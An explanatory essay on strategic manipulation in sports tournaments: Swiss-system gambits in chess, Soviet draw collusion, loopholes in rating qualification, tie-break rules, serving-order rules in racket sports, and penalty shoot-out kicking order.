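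Swiss-system pairing starts with the group of players who have the most points and splits it by rating into an upper and a lower half. The highest-rated player in the upper half plays the highest-rated in the lower half, the second-highest plays the second-highest, and so on. In a group of eight, the pairs are 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8. If this breaks a rule, a computer program reorders the lower half, and if that doesn't help, it swaps players between the halves. A player left without an opponent drops into the next group and plays somebody with fewer points.

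FIDE's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (2025) contains the main pairing restrictions. Two players may not meet twice. Nobody should have the same colour three times in a row or play three more games with one colour than the other, though the last round may be an exception for players with more than half the possible points. If the number of rounds is odd, half the players still have an extra game with White. *Most Swiss-system tournaments are unfair* (Csató, 2024) examines the fairness of this imbalance.

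The pairings also have to be reproducible, so that any arbiter who follows the rules gets the same ones. This protects players from favouritism, but it also means that a player who knows the other results can in principle work out their next opponent before finishing a game.

### An early loss that pays

In a "Swiss gambit", a player deliberately draws or loses an early game to meet weaker opponents afterwards. A gambit in chess is a sacrifice of material for a later advantage. According to The Spectator's *Grand Swiss gambit*, players who boast of a Swiss gambit are usually joking about a bad start.

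Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023), in *The Swiss Gambit*, showed that a deliberate early loss can work in a tournament of only eight players and three rounds. The players are A to H, from strongest to weakest, and the first round pairs A with E, B with F, C with G and D with H. Everyone can predict the results, including some draws between players of similar strength.

| | D always tries to win | D loses the first game on purpose |
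|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Beats H | Loses to H |
| Round 2 | Loses to A or B | Beats F |
| Round 3 | Loses to C | Beats E |
| Points | 1 | 2 |
| Final place | 5th | 4th |

If D wins the first game, D joins A, B and C on one point and is the weakest of the four. D then loses twice and finishes behind E, a weaker player who lost in the first round and then played other first-round losers.

If D loses to H, D is the strongest player in the bottom group and beats F. C, D and H then have one point each, so one of them has to play someone from a lower group. D can't meet H again, and the program pairs C with H and D with E. Losing to H therefore gives D two certain wins in place of one.

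The gambit puts D in fourth place, matching D's strength, but distorts the rest of the table. H rises from last to sixth, and E falls from fourth to seventh. After the gambit, four of the 28 pairs of players finish in the wrong order, compared with one under honest play.

This example shows that the Swiss system with Dutch pairing isn't strategyproof. It also isn't always monotone, since D finishes lower by winning.

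Players at the bottom can have another reason to lose. If the number of players is odd, one of them sits out each round and normally receives a full point for this bye. The bye goes to a player with as low a score as possible, and nobody can get it twice. Suppose a player could draw in the second-to-last round but will get the bye in the last round only by losing. Losing then brings one point over the two rounds, while drawing brings half a point plus the result of the last game, which averages less than half a point for a weak player. FIDE allows organisers to award fewer points for the bye, and reducing it to half a point would remove this incentive.

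### How often a gambit would work

To test whether gambits matter in realistic tournaments, Cseh and colleagues simulated 1,000 five-round tournaments of 32 players each, using a pairing program that FIDE endorses. They drew the ratings at random between 1000 and 2600, roughly from beginner to strong grandmaster, because many amateur events last one day and attract a mixed field.

They used two models of game results. In the realistic model, results are random, with probabilities that Otto Milvang had fitted to almost four million games. The probabilities depend on both players' ratings and on who has White. For example, a player rated 2400 with White wins 63% of games against a player rated 2200, draws 26% and loses 11%. In the predictable model, a game is a draw if Milvang's probability of a draw is at least 20%, and otherwise the higher-rated player wins.

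Gambits are easy to find in the predictable model because the program can play out the rest of the tournament after a win, a draw and a loss, then pick the result that leads to the best final place. Five-round tournaments had about 12 opportunities each, or one for every four games in the first three rounds. Eleven-round tournaments had 54, because a player has more time to profit from the early loss. The average gambit gained the player a little over two places in five rounds and about three in 11.

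Doubling the spread of ratings from 800 to 1600 points also doubled the number of opportunities to gain from a deliberate loss. Cseh and colleagues explain that a wider spread leads to fewer draws, so strong players have more wins to give away and collect more points afterwards.

When results are random, the program simulates the rest of the tournament 200 times after the normal result and 200 times after each worse one. It recommends a gambit only if the final places after the worse result are significantly better at the 5% level. Simpler methods, such as comparing the average or median place, led players to lose places.

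With this test, the program found almost no opportunities for a gambit. In the few games where the test favored one, the average gain in rank was about zero, which is disappointing for a method that acts only on significant differences. This is probably because the program examined dozens of games per tournament, so some differences would have passed the test by chance.

Milvang's figures suggest why it is so hard to gain from a deliberate early loss. Against a 2200 player, a 2400 player scores 0.76 points on average with White and about 0.70 with Black, compared with about 0.5 against an equal. Facing an opponent rated 200 points lower therefore adds about 0.23 points per game. Even if all four remaining opponents in a five-round tournament were that much weaker, the player would recover only about 0.9 of the point given up in the first round. In practice the advantage shrinks sooner, because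 a player who keeps winning is again paired with stronger opponents.

Some of the simulations' assumptions favour the gambler. Only one player gambles, does so only once, and decides after all other games in the round have finished. A real player might manage to decide last by playing slowly, but could not run 600 simulations at the board, because the rules forbid computers. If several strong players gambled in the same round, they would also meet one another among the losers.

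Other assumptions may hide opportunities. Cseh and colleagues measured the average final place, but a player who wins a prize only by finishing in the top two may accept a worse average for a better chance of doing so. Their standard setup also had fewer rounds and a much wider spread of ratings than an elite event. They also found few opportunities in separate tests with 11 rounds and with a narrower spread of ratings, and they suggest simulating longer professional events next.

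### Anand on the Isle of Man

The best-known suspected gambit is Viswanathan Anand's at the 2019 Grand Swiss on the Isle of Man. The event had 154 players and 11 rounds, and offered a place in the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Anand, a five-time world champion and the fourth seed, lost to Evgeniy Najer in the first round, then recovered so well that some commentators spoke of a Swiss gambit.

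The game gives little support to the idea that Anand lost on purpose. FIDE's *Grand Swiss started with an upset* describes how Najer gave up a piece to attack and beat Anand in 30 moves. Najer relied more on intuition than calculation and was not sure of winning until Anand resigned. A player who wanted to lose could have found an easier way than inviting a complicated attack that might fail.

Anand scored six points in the next eight games and was half a point behind the leaders with two rounds left. In the next round he had White and an equal position against Wang Hao of China, but he made several mistakes and lost in 28 moves, according to ChessBase India's *Grand Swiss 2019 round ten report* (2019). The Hindu reported that Anand finished 26th with 6½ points, while Wang Hao tied for first with Fabiano Caruana on eight points, won on the tie-break and took the Candidates place.

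Even if Anand lost the first-round game deliberately, the loss didn't help. Anand faced weaker opponents for a few rounds, but the opposition was as strong as ever by the time the Candidates place was at stake. Nobody can know where Anand would have finished after winning that first game.

The 2023 Grand Swiss is a better example for believers in the gambit. Brams and Ismail (2024), in *Multi-Tier Tournaments*, point out that the winner lost in the first round and then had the weakest average opposition of the top five, partly because of that loss. But such cases are easy to pick out afterwards. Thirty players lost in the first round in 2019, and there were no rumours about those who never recovered.

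### Multi-tier tournaments

Steven Brams and Mehmet Ismail propose replacing the Swiss system with a series of small round robins. They divide the players into tiers by rating, and the lowest tier plays first. Its best players move up to the next tier, and so on until a final tier decides the title.

In their main example, 20 players form three tiers:

- The eight lowest-rated players play one another, and the top two advance.
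- Those two join the next six by rating for another round robin of eight, and again the top two advance.
- The last two qualifiers join the six highest-rated players, and the winner of this round robin wins the tournament.

A player's score in a tier is wins minus losses, divided by games played. If two players have the same score, the tie-breaks are, in order, the result between them, the number of wins, the lower average number of moves needed to win, and a lottery.

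Brams and Ismail argue informally, but do not prove, that nobody would want to lose on purpose. A lower rating means starting in a lower tier and having to qualify more often, and a loss within a tier lowers the score that decides who advances.

The first part holds as long as only the last tier has prizes. If the lower tiers had prizes too, a player likely to finish last in one tier might prefer to be the favourite in the tier below.

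The second part fails in their main example because two players advance together. Pauly and Vong found the same problem in group stages. Suppose X has won all six games in the lowest tier and plays Z in the last round. Y and Z have four wins each, and Y has beaten Z. The other five players have two wins each. The table shows what happens if Y loses its last game.

| Player | Wins before the last round | If X beats Z | If Z beats X |
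|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 7 wins, advances | 6 wins, advances |
| Y | 4 | 4 wins, advances | 4 wins, out |
| Z | 4 | 4 wins, out | 5 wins, advances |

X finishes first whatever happens, and by losing it can put Z in the next tier instead of Y. If Y wins its last game, Y advances anyway and X's loss changes nothing. X therefore risks nothing by losing and gains if Z is the weaker opponent. The gain is small because only one of X's seven opponents in the next tier changes. If X beats Y half the time and Z 80% of the time, the swap adds 0.3 expected wins for X and gives it a weaker rival for the places in the last tier.

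Their second example avoids the problem by letting only one player advance from each group, as Vong's theorem requires. Thirty players form three groups of ten with similar average ratings, and the three winners join seven higher-rated players in the final.

The drawback is a longer tournament for lower-seeded players who do well. A group winner plays 18 games to compete for the title in a field of 37, while the top seeds play only nine. The Grand Swiss needs 11 rounds for 154 players.

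Brams and Ismail also tested their main format on the 20 highest-rated active players of February 2024, using 1,209 past games between them. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Levon Aronian climbed from the lowest tier to the final tier, where Magnus Carlsen won. This shows that low seeds can advance, but not whether players would manipulate the format, since the games weren't played under it.

### Repairs within the Swiss system

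Organisers who want to keep the Swiss system could make the early loss less useful by using the Dubov system, which FIDE also approves. It tries to even out the average rating of the opponents met by players with the same score. Under FIDE's *Dubov System* (2025), players who have had weak opponents are paired with highly rated ones. In the eight-player example, this would favour pairing D, who had met only H and F, with C in the last round. D would probably have lost and ended with one point, as under honest play.

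The Dubov system still pairs players by score, as Brams and Ismail note, so a loss can still change who a player meets. It also counters a deliberate early loss only after the player has climbed back into a group with players who have faced harder opponents, which a short tournament may not leave time for.

The ranking could also account for the strength of opponents. Many of the tie-breaks that chess tournaments use to separate players with equal points already do this, which makes a gambit less attractive to anyone who expects a tie. But a tie-break can't offset the full point that D gained in the example.

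Another way is to fix all the pairings before the first round, as the Champions League does in its single table. A loss then no longer affects which opponents a player faces, and if points decide the ranking, the usual arithmetic applies again. However, the best players might never meet, and a player with an easy schedule could win. Pairing by score exists to prevent this, but it also let D meet F and E.

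Cseh and colleagues list a strategyproof version of the Swiss system as an open problem. They consider it worth solving even though gambits hardly ever work, because the theoretical possibility alone annoys chess players.

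## Draw agreements, rating qualification and tie-breaks in chess

Two chess players can end a game early by agreeing to a draw, which gives each half a point. Equally strong players lose nothing on average by doing this, since each could expect half a point from playing on. They also save hours of work, and in a tournament that lasts weeks, a rested player has an advantage over a tired one.

Players from one country can agree in advance to draw their games with each other. A game is worth one point in total however it ends, so a draw doesn't change the partners' combined score. If they cared only about getting one of them into first place, they would do better to lose on purpose to whichever of them was leading, as the theory of coalitions suggests. But with a pact to draw, nobody has to give up their own chances, and every partner saves strength for the games against outsiders.

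### Soviet players, 1940–78

In 1952 Soviet players took the top five places at the Interzonal in Saltsjöbaden, a qualifier for the next Candidates Tournament. They drew all ten games against one another, and only one lasted more than 22 moves. *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a chess history blog, reprints an editorial from the American magazine Chess Review that proposed separate tournaments for Soviet and Western players, with a match between the winners.

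Moul and Nye's *Did the Soviets collude?* (2009) tested whether Soviet players acted as a cartel, using games from international qualifying tournaments and from Soviet championships between 1940 and 1978. Equal strength or a cautious style would lead to draws in both kinds of event, whereas cartel members would draw with each other more often in the international ones, where they had outsiders to beat. The results fitted a cartel that drew on purpose, not ordinary competition.

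Moul and Nye then simulated the five Candidates Tournaments from 1950 to 1962, all of which Soviet players won. They estimated the probability of such a sweep at 60% with collusion and 25% without it. A 2006 version of the study, which covered games up to 1964, had put the probability with collusion above 75%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Cheating in world chess championships is nothing new, study suggests*.

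The sweep alone is weak evidence of collusion. Someone who initially thought collusion and honest play equally likely would put the probability of collusion at about 70% after learning of the sweep. The comparison between the two kinds of event is better evidence, but it depends on knowing how strong the players were.

*Calculating Collusion* disputes the historical ratings used in the 2006 version. Those ratings made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite for the 1953 Candidates Tournament, with a 27% chance of winning if the Soviet players did not collude and 8% if they did. Yet Vasily Smyslov, who won the tournament, had a post-war record of four wins, nine draws and no losses against Reshevsky. Soviet and Western players seldom met, so their ratings may not have been comparable. If the ratings overstated the strength of the Western players, the chance of a Soviet sweep without collusion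 was higher than 25%.

### Fischer's complaint

At the 1962 Candidates Tournament in Curaçao, eight players were to play each other four times. Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve of their games with one another, in 19 moves on average. Petrosian won with 17½ points, Keres and Geller had 17, and the American Bobby Fischer came fourth with 14. That August, Fischer wrote in Sports Illustrated of "open collusion between the Russian players" and vowed never to play in such a tournament again. The Gift of Chess' *The Game of Kings* (2018) records that a Soviet newspaper called this slander by a player who had suffered a fiasco.

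The drawing pact is the best supported of Fischer's several accusations. Viktor Korchnoi, a Soviet player who was not part of it, later wrote that Petrosian had agreed with Geller to draw all their games and that the two had persuaded Keres to join. *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, an article on the chess site Lichess, quotes this but treats it as Korchnoi's opinion rather than first-hand knowledge.

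In the 25th of the 28 rounds, Petrosian agreed to a draw with Keres after 14 moves, although a modern chess program rates Petrosian's position as almost two pawns better. Keres was a close rival for first place, so Petrosian had good reason to play on unless they had arranged the draw beforehand. But Petrosian also offered Fischer a draw from a better position late in the tournament, so he may just have been cautious.

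Fischer also suggested that Korchnoi had lost on purpose to all three leaders in the third cycle. Korchnoi denied it and argued that Petrosian would not have won the tournament if those games had gone the other way. He was nearly right, since three wins instead of three losses would have put him level with Petrosian on 16½. The losses hurt Korchnoi's own result so much that the accusation is less plausible, but this doesn't disprove it.

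The draws do not explain why Fischer finished 3½ points behind. Eliot Hearst wrote in Chess Life that month that if Fischer had won the first few games, drawing with one another would have been the Soviet players' worst strategy, because they would have fallen further behind.

FIDE nevertheless replaced the Candidates round robin with knockout matches. In a knockout match, two compatriots who draw every game gain no advantage over the other players, and one of them is still eliminated. FIDE already had a rule that no more than three players from one country could qualify from the Interzonal. In 1962 this rule excluded Leonid Stein. He won the play-off for the last place, but it went to Pal Benko because three other Soviet players had qualified.

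The Candidates Tournament has been a round robin again since 2013. Under FIDE's regulations for 2026, players from the same country met as early as possible in each half of the tournament. At that stage they can't yet tell which of them will need the points, so it is harder for one to help another by losing on purpose. Early pairings don't prevent a pact to draw every game.

### Limits on draw offers

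FIDE's first Laws of Chess, in 1929, barred players from agreeing to a draw before move 30. FIDE dropped this rule in 1952, brought back a version of it in 1962 with a loss for both players as the penalty, and dropped it again in 1964. Players had got around it by repeating the same position three times, which also makes the game a draw, and arbiters were unable or unwilling to stop them.

In 2005 the organisers of a tournament in Sofia banned direct draw offers. Players could ask the chief arbiter for a draw only after a threefold repetition, in a perpetual check, or in a position that theory considers drawn. Grandmasters objected at first that players who wanted a draw could still repeat moves, according to Chess Daily News' *This was recently published on the Topalov fan site*.

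There is some evidence that such rules reduce short draws. Doggers reports in *What short draws?* that the statistician Jeff Sonas found short draws became more common through the 1990s and early 2000s, then fell steeply from 2006. The timing of the fall is consistent with an effect of the Sofia rule, but a comparison of tournaments with and without the rule would be better evidence.

Limits on draw agreements seem to have done little to reduce draws overall. The players in the 2018 world championship match could not agree to a draw before move 30, and they still drew all 12 classical games. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that draws increased after the Covid pandemic, and that special anti-draw formats were used in only a few elite tournaments. Strong players also draw more because they make fewer mistakes, so a high draw rate is poor evidence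 of collusion. Brams and Ismail's *Fairer Chess* (2021) cites draw rates of 35% for non-elite players and 58% for elite players.

What players stand to gain also affects how often they draw. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) attributes an unusually low draw rate in a recent sample of top games partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

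Three games at the World Rapid and Blitz Championships in December 2023 show where FIDE drew the line, as *Chess.com Restricts Draw Offers In Multiple Prize Events* (2023) describes:

- Vladimir Fedoseev agreed to a draw on move nine in the last round of the rapid event, which secured second place and $50,000. FIDE let the result stand.
- Lei Tingjie offered a draw after three moves in the women's event. It was a poor choice, because Lei missed the play-off and the opponent, Anastasia Bodnaruk, went on to win the title.
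- Ian Nepomniachtchi and Daniil Dubov played a 13-move draw in the blitz event, and the chief arbiter gave both a loss, because FIDE prohibits draws by collusion.

Nepomniachtchi and Dubov spent the game moving their knights around the board and back. If they had instead copied an old drawn game with sensible-looking moves, the arbiter would have had much less evidence against them.

While the championships were still going on, Chess.com announced that, starting in 2024, it would disable the draw button until move 30 in several of its online prize events. It described the timing as a coincidence. In the 2026 Candidates Tournament, players could not agree to a draw before Black's 40th move, though they could still claim one by threefold repetition.

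Another approach is to make a draw worth less, for example by awarding three points for a win and one for a draw. Two colluding players who meet twice then do best to win one game each, which gives them three points apiece instead of the two they would get from two draws. Under chess's usual scoring, trading wins earns the same as drawing both games, so a rule meant to discourage lazy draws can give players a new reason to fix results.

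### A place for the highest-rated player

After each game, a player's Elo rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the player's score and E is the score expected from the difference in ratings. For top players, K is 10. E is 0.5 against an equal opponent and about 0.75 against one rated 200 points lower. Beating an equal opponent therefore adds 5 points, while beating the weaker one adds about 2.5 and losing to them subtracts about 7.5.

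Nobody can raise a rating by losing, because the rating change always increases with the game score. But players choose when and against whom they play, and until recently one place in the Candidates Tournament went to the highest-rated player who had not qualified otherwise. The player in the lead could protect that lead by not playing, while a player slightly behind could add games before the deadline and stop once the rating was high enough.

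FIDE set a minimum number of games to keep out inactive players. In 2022 it suspended Sergey Karjakin, who had publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and gave his place in the Candidates Tournament to the highest-rated player with at least 30 games in the past year. Ding Liren of China had a high enough rating but had played only four games, largely because of pandemic travel restrictions. The Chinese federation organised events in which Ding played 28 games in about a month. He finished second in the Candidates and became world champion in 2023.

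In December 2023 Alireza Firouzja was just behind Wesley So in the race for the rating place. A club in Chartres, France, arranged matches for Firouzja against three much lower-rated grandmasters, and FIDE questioned whether they should count. Firouzja then won all seven games at an open tournament in Rouen in the last days of the year and took the place.

FIDE responded by using the average of six monthly ratings, so that a last-minute tournament could no longer decide the qualifying place. For the 2026 Candidates, a player also needed to have played at least 40 games in the year before January 2026.

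Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, had a high enough rating to qualify for the 2026 Candidates Tournament but had not played enough games. According to the anonymous blog *How They Qualified* (2026), he entered four small North American opens and scored 20 wins and two draws against opponents with an average rating of 2090. He played only one classical game against a grandmaster after June 2025, according to *2026 FIDE Candidates Tournament*. Critics called it "Mickey Mouse" qualification, and Nakamura replied, "I'm following the rules as they're written."

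In October 2025, while Nakamura was still adding to his game count, FIDE changed how it calculates ratings above 2650. It had treated every rating gap of more than 400 points as a gap of 400, so a top player gained 0.8 points for beating anyone that much weaker. The gain now shrinks as the gap widens, falling to 0.1 and then to zero beyond 735 points.

A player rated 2810 who scored 20 wins and two draws against opponents all rated 2090 would gain about 8 rating points under the old rule and lose about 8 under the new one. At a later open in Washington, Nakamura won on tie-breaks but lost rating points, and the new rule increased the loss, according to *Nakamura Clinches Candidates Spot As FIDE Announces Cyprus As 2026 Host*.

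The change did not stop Nakamura, who needed games rather than points. *Candidates Tournament 2026* recounts that grandmaster David Howell called it "short-sighted and flawed" and argued instead for a minimum average opponent rating, which would have addressed the actual loophole. Howell also thought the new rule would mostly hurt players who make their living from open tournaments.

Ding, Firouzja and Nakamura all tried to win the games they played. The rules let them choose convenient games, which is a different flaw from rewarding a loss. Awarding a qualifying place by rating also created a risk of thrown games, since an opponent with nothing at stake could have given up a few rating points to help someone else qualify. FIDE never found that this had happened in any of the three cases.

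In July 2026 FIDE abolished the rating place, as Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification* (2026) reported. For the 2028 Candidates Tournament, FIDE will fill the eight places through four routes, with two places each:

- the 2027 Grand Swiss
- the 2027 World Cup
- the Total Chess World Championship Tour of 2026–27
- the FIDE Circuit, a ranking of results over 2026 and 2027

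The Circuit also leaves room for organisers to arrange events that help a particular player qualify. In December 2023, organisers in Chennai put on a strong tournament at short notice, and Gukesh Dommaraju won it and took that cycle's Circuit place. Counting two years of results instead of one makes a single late event less decisive.

A flaw like the one Dagaev and Sonin found in football also remains, because the Circuit places go to the two highest-ranked players who have not qualified otherwise. Suppose Q is second in the Circuit and P is third. If Q finishes in the top two of the Grand Swiss, P gets a Circuit place. If they meet in the last round of the Grand Swiss and P can no longer finish in the top two, P may do better to lose. P might end up with fewer Circuit points but could qualify for the Candidates.

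### Tie-breaks that depend on other players

Swiss tournaments often end with several players level on points. The Buchholz tie-break ranks these players by their opponents' total score, on the reasoning that a higher total means a harder schedule.

The tie-break's weakness is that it depends on games the tied players don't play. Suppose P and Q have finished level on points, with Buchholz scores of 14 and 14½. One game is still going on, between A, whom P beat in the first round, and B, whom neither P nor Q has played. If A wins, P's Buchholz score rises to 15 and P finishes ahead of Q. If B wins, Q stays ahead. A and B may be far down the table with nothing at stake, and B may be a friend of P's. Rubinstein's third condition rules out this dependence on irrelevant matches.

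Buchholz can't break ties in a round robin, because tied players have met the same field and their opponents' scores add up to the same total. Organisers instead use the Sonneborn–Berger score, which adds the full scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with. At Saltsjöbaden in 1952, four players tied for the fifth and last qualifying place, and the Soviet player Yuri Averbakh won it on this tie-break by a tiny margin. His draws with the four Soviet players who finished above him each added half of a high score.

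FIDE's rules for the 2026 Candidates Tournament required a play-off with faster games to break a tie for first place, so the Sonneborn–Berger score could not decide the winner. FIDE divided the prize money equally among tied players, so tie-breaks did not affect what anyone earned. Each half point was worth 5,000 euros, which gave players a reason to try even when they could no longer win the tournament. Two players who share their winnings would not have this incentive when they play each other, because together they would receive 10,000 euros whatever the result.

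### The shared blitz title

A play-off avoids these problems, but it needs a way to end. On 31 December 2024 Magnus Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi met in the final of the World Blitz Championship, where each player starts a game with three minutes. Carlsen won the first two games and Nepomniachtchi the next two. The rules then called for single games until somebody won. After three draws, Carlsen suggested that they share the title, and FIDE's president, Arkady Dvorkovich, agreed. According to *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*, nobody had shared an individual chess world title before.

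The regulations required the players to repeat the procedure "until the first game won by one of the players". They also let the president decide unforeseen situations, though a series of draws is easy to foresee in chess. While the two players waited for an answer, a camera recorded Carlsen saying that they could play short draws until FIDE gave up. He later said this was a joke and denied having fixed anything.

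Whatever Carlsen meant, open-ended sudden death does give two finalists this power. Neither loses anything by drawing, so if both prefer to share, they can keep drawing for as long as they like. The organisers can only punish them, which requires proving that the draws were deliberate.

FIDE said that the decision set no precedent (RNZ, 2025), and then changed the World Blitz Championship rule so that a single Armageddon game would settle a final that was level after four games (TarjeiJS, 2025). In an Armageddon game, White has more time but a draw counts as a win for Black, so one player always wins.

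An Armageddon game treats the players unequally, and organisers have to guess how much extra time makes up for it. The 2026 Candidates rules let the players settle this by bidding. White would start with four minutes, and each player would secretly bid the time they would accept to play Black. The lower bidder would play Black with the time they bid. Players can gain by bidding dishonestly, since someone who would accept two and a half minutes but expects the opponent to bid three does better to bid just under three.

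### Letting a chess engine break the tie

Fast games test a different skill from classical ones, so a player who is better at fast games has a reason to let a classical match end in a tie. In the last classical game of the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen offered Fabiano Caruana a draw while in a better position, then won the rapid play-off 3–0.

Anbarci and Ismail (2022), in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, propose to break such ties by the quality of the moves. A chess engine, a program far stronger than any human, evaluates each position in units of a pawn. For each move j, the method subtracts the engine's value for the move played, v(aⱼ), from its value for the best move, v(a*), and adds up these differences over the match. The player with the lower total pawn loss wins the tie-break.

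Under Anbarci and Ismail's rule, a draw offer counts as a move. When Carlsen offered Caruana a draw, the engine evaluated the position as one pawn in Carlsen's favour. A draw is worth zero, so the offer would have added one pawn to Carlsen's loss in that game, raising it from 5.2 to 6.2, above Caruana's 5.9. Anbarci and Ismail conclude that Carlsen would have played on under their rule.

A tie-break based on pawn loss produced a winner in all nine world championship matches that had ended level since 1910, which comprised 286 games and about 25,000 moves. The recent matches were very close. In 2018, Carlsen's total was 27.5 and Caruana's was 27.8. If the rule ignored differences of less than 5%, four of the nine matches would still be tied. At the 2022 US Women's Championship, Irina Krush lost an Armageddon game to Jennifer Yu after making an illegal move in time trouble. Under the pawn-loss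 rule, Krush would have won the title with a total of 159 to Yu's 189.

Anbarci and Ismail call their mechanism strategyproof, but they support this with examples, not a proof. They point out that a player who senses having the higher pawn loss will be less willing to agree to a draw, while the player with the lower loss will be more willing. A player whose pawn loss is two pawns lower before the last game of a level match needs only a draw, and could even make a draw offer that adds one pawn to that loss. The rule removes the better speed player's advantage, but it gives the player who has made fewer errors a similar reason to play safe.

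Anbarci and Ismail use the total loss rather than the average loss per move because a player can lower an average by prolonging a drawn game with easy moves. But the total normally grows with every inaccurate move, so it favours players whose games are short. In a Swiss tournament, a player who had made several quick draws with memorised opening moves would have a total near zero, while a rival on the same score who had fought out long games would have a high one. They acknowledge a case for leaving out openings that usually lead to a draw, and suggest this for future research.

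They also concede that a player who wants to win should sometimes avoid the engine's first choice, because the opponent may have memorised the best reply. They consider this harmless, since winning the game is worth more than winning the tie-break. But if a risky attempt to win ends in a draw, the player does worse in the tie-break, so the rule somewhat discourages such attempts.

The result also depends on the engine and its settings. In a 1987 game between Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, the engine calculated Karpov's loss as about −200 pawns, which would mean he had played far better than the engine. The anomaly disappeared when the engine searched more deeply. Anbarci and Ismail propose that organisers publish the settings in advance and allow a second evaluation if the director doubts the first. In their data, a single game accounted for most of the difference in two of the nine matches,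 so they suggest that organisers could leave out each player's best and worst games.

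## Serving order and penalty shoot-outs

In most sports played as a series of points, such as badminton and volleyball, the result of one point decides who serves the next. Serving is usually an advantage, so a rule that gives the serve to the loser of a point might reward a player for losing one on purpose. Steven Brams, Mehmet Ismail, Marc Kilgour and Walter Stromquist studied this problem.

### Who serves next

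In badminton, squash and volleyball, whoever wins a point serves the next one. Brams, Ismail and colleagues (2018), in *Catch-Up*, call this the Standard Rule and compare it with three alternatives:

- Under the Catch-Up Rule, the loser of the last point serves.
- Under both Trailing Rules, the player who is behind serves. When the score becomes level, the first version (TRa) gives the serve to the player who was ahead before the last point, and the second (TRb) gives it to the player who was behind.

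In one model, player A serves first, and players A and B win points on their own serves with probabilities p and q. In one example, the game is played to two points and p and q are both 2/3.

| How A wins the game | Standard Rule | Catch-Up Rule | TRb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the first two points | 12/27 | 6/27 | 6/27 |
| Wins the first and third | 2/27 | 8/27 | 4/27 |
| Wins the second and third | 2/27 | 2/27 | 4/27 |
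| A's chance of winning | 16/27 | 16/27 | 14/27 |
| Expected length in points | 7/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

TRa gives the same figures as the Catch-Up Rule in a game this short. The game needs a third point only if the players split the first two. Under the Standard Rule, the winner of the first point serves the second, so the players split them a third of the time. Under the Catch-Up Rule, the loser of the first point serves the second, so they split them two-thirds of the time.

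Brams and colleagues prove the surprising result that the Standard and Catch-Up Rules give A the same chance of winning a game to any number of points n. If we write down in advance the results of A's first n serves and B's first n − 1, the lists cover 2n − 1 points, so exactly one player wins at least n of them. That player wins the game under either rule, because the game always ends before anybody needs a serve that isn't on the lists. For example, when B is about to serve under the Standard Rule, A has lost one more serve than B has. If B has already served n − 1 times, B's points from those serves and from A's lost serves add up to n, so B has already won.

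The Catch-Up Rule makes games longer on average whenever p + q is greater than 1. When p and q are both 2/3, a game to 11 points that a player must win by two lasts 20.4 points on average instead of 17.5, and it reaches 10–10 about 25% of the time instead of 12%. Brams and colleagues see this as the rule's main advantage, because it keeps games close without changing who is likely to win.

They also recommend the Catch-Up Rule for volleyball, which is odd. The receiving team has the advantage in volleyball because it can set up a spike, so p + q is below 1 and their own theorem implies that the rule would shorten games. If the serving team won only a third of the points, a tie-break that a team must win by two points would last three points on average under the Catch-Up Rule and six under the Standard Rule.

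### Losing a point to keep the serve

The Catch-Up Rule is strategyproof even though the loser of a point serves next. If A serves and loses the point, A serves again but B has one more point, so A can't be better off than before the rally. A's chance of winning the game before the rally is a weighted average of the chances after winning the rally and after losing it. Since losing leaves A no better off, winning must leave A no worse off. The same reasoning covers the receiver, who gains a point by winning the rally while the server stays the same. Under the Standard Rule, a server who wins a point keeps the serve and is better off than before, so losing the point can't help the server.

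This argument fails for the Trailing Rules, because the next server depends on the score. In a game to two points under TRb, suppose A deliberately loses the first point. A is behind and serves again. If A wins that point, the score is 1–1, and A serves once more because A was behind before the tie. A therefore wins the game with probability p². An honest A wins with probability

p(1 − q) + pq(1 − q) + (1 − p)p²,

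and this is smaller than p² exactly when p² + q² > 1. For equally good players, losing the first point pays if the server wins more than about 71% of points. At 75%, A wins the game 56% of the time by giving away the first point and 47% of the time by playing honestly. At the 2/3 used in the table, A should try to win.

Under TRa, B would serve at 1–1, so A would get only one extra serve for the lost point. Brams and colleagues prove that TRa is strategyproof in a game of any length if p + q > 1.

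Tennis fixes the serving order in advance. In a tie-break, one player serves the first point, and then the players alternate, serving two points each. The result of a point doesn't change who serves next, so nobody can gain by losing one.

### Does kicking first help?

In football, if a knockout match is still level after extra time, each team takes five penalty kicks. Under the usual rule, the winner of a coin toss chooses whether to kick first or second, and the team that kicks first does so in every round. If the teams are level after five rounds, they go to sudden death, continuing one round at a time until one scores and the other doesn't. UEFA made shoot-outs more common in 2021 by no longer using away goals to break ties in two-match contests. For perfectly matched teams, the probability of a shoot-out rose from below 5% to nearly 15%.

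In 2010 Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta found that the team kicking first had won 60.5% of 269 shoot-outs. They attributed this to psychological pressure on the second team, which more often has to kick when it is behind. Coaches seem to believe in the advantage, and in two surveys about 90% of those asked said they would choose to kick first. Later studies found smaller differences. *Fairer Shootouts in Soccer* (Brams, Ismail and Kilgour, 2023) cites win rates for the first team of 53.3% in 540 shoot-outs, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 55% in 1,623.

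The largest and newest samples show no advantage for the team that kicks first. In *Penalty shootouts are tough, but the alternating order is fair* (2023), that team won 48.8% of 1,759 shoot-outs. *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?* (Csató and Petróczy, 2025) reports that Pipke examined 7,116 shoot-outs and also found no effect. If the true win rate of first-kicking teams were 52%, a sample of 7,116 would show a statistically significant difference about nine times in ten.

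Csató and Petróczy also studied the 268 shoot-outs in UEFA's club competitions from 2000 to 2025 and found no significant effect of the kicking order. In the earlier seasons, the team kicking first won more often by over ten percentage points, but those seasons had only 129 shoot-outs. A modest advantage could still exist in some competitions. Kassis and colleagues argued that what matters is winning the toss and being able to choose the order, since toss winners won 66% of 65 shoot-outs, but that sample is even smaller.

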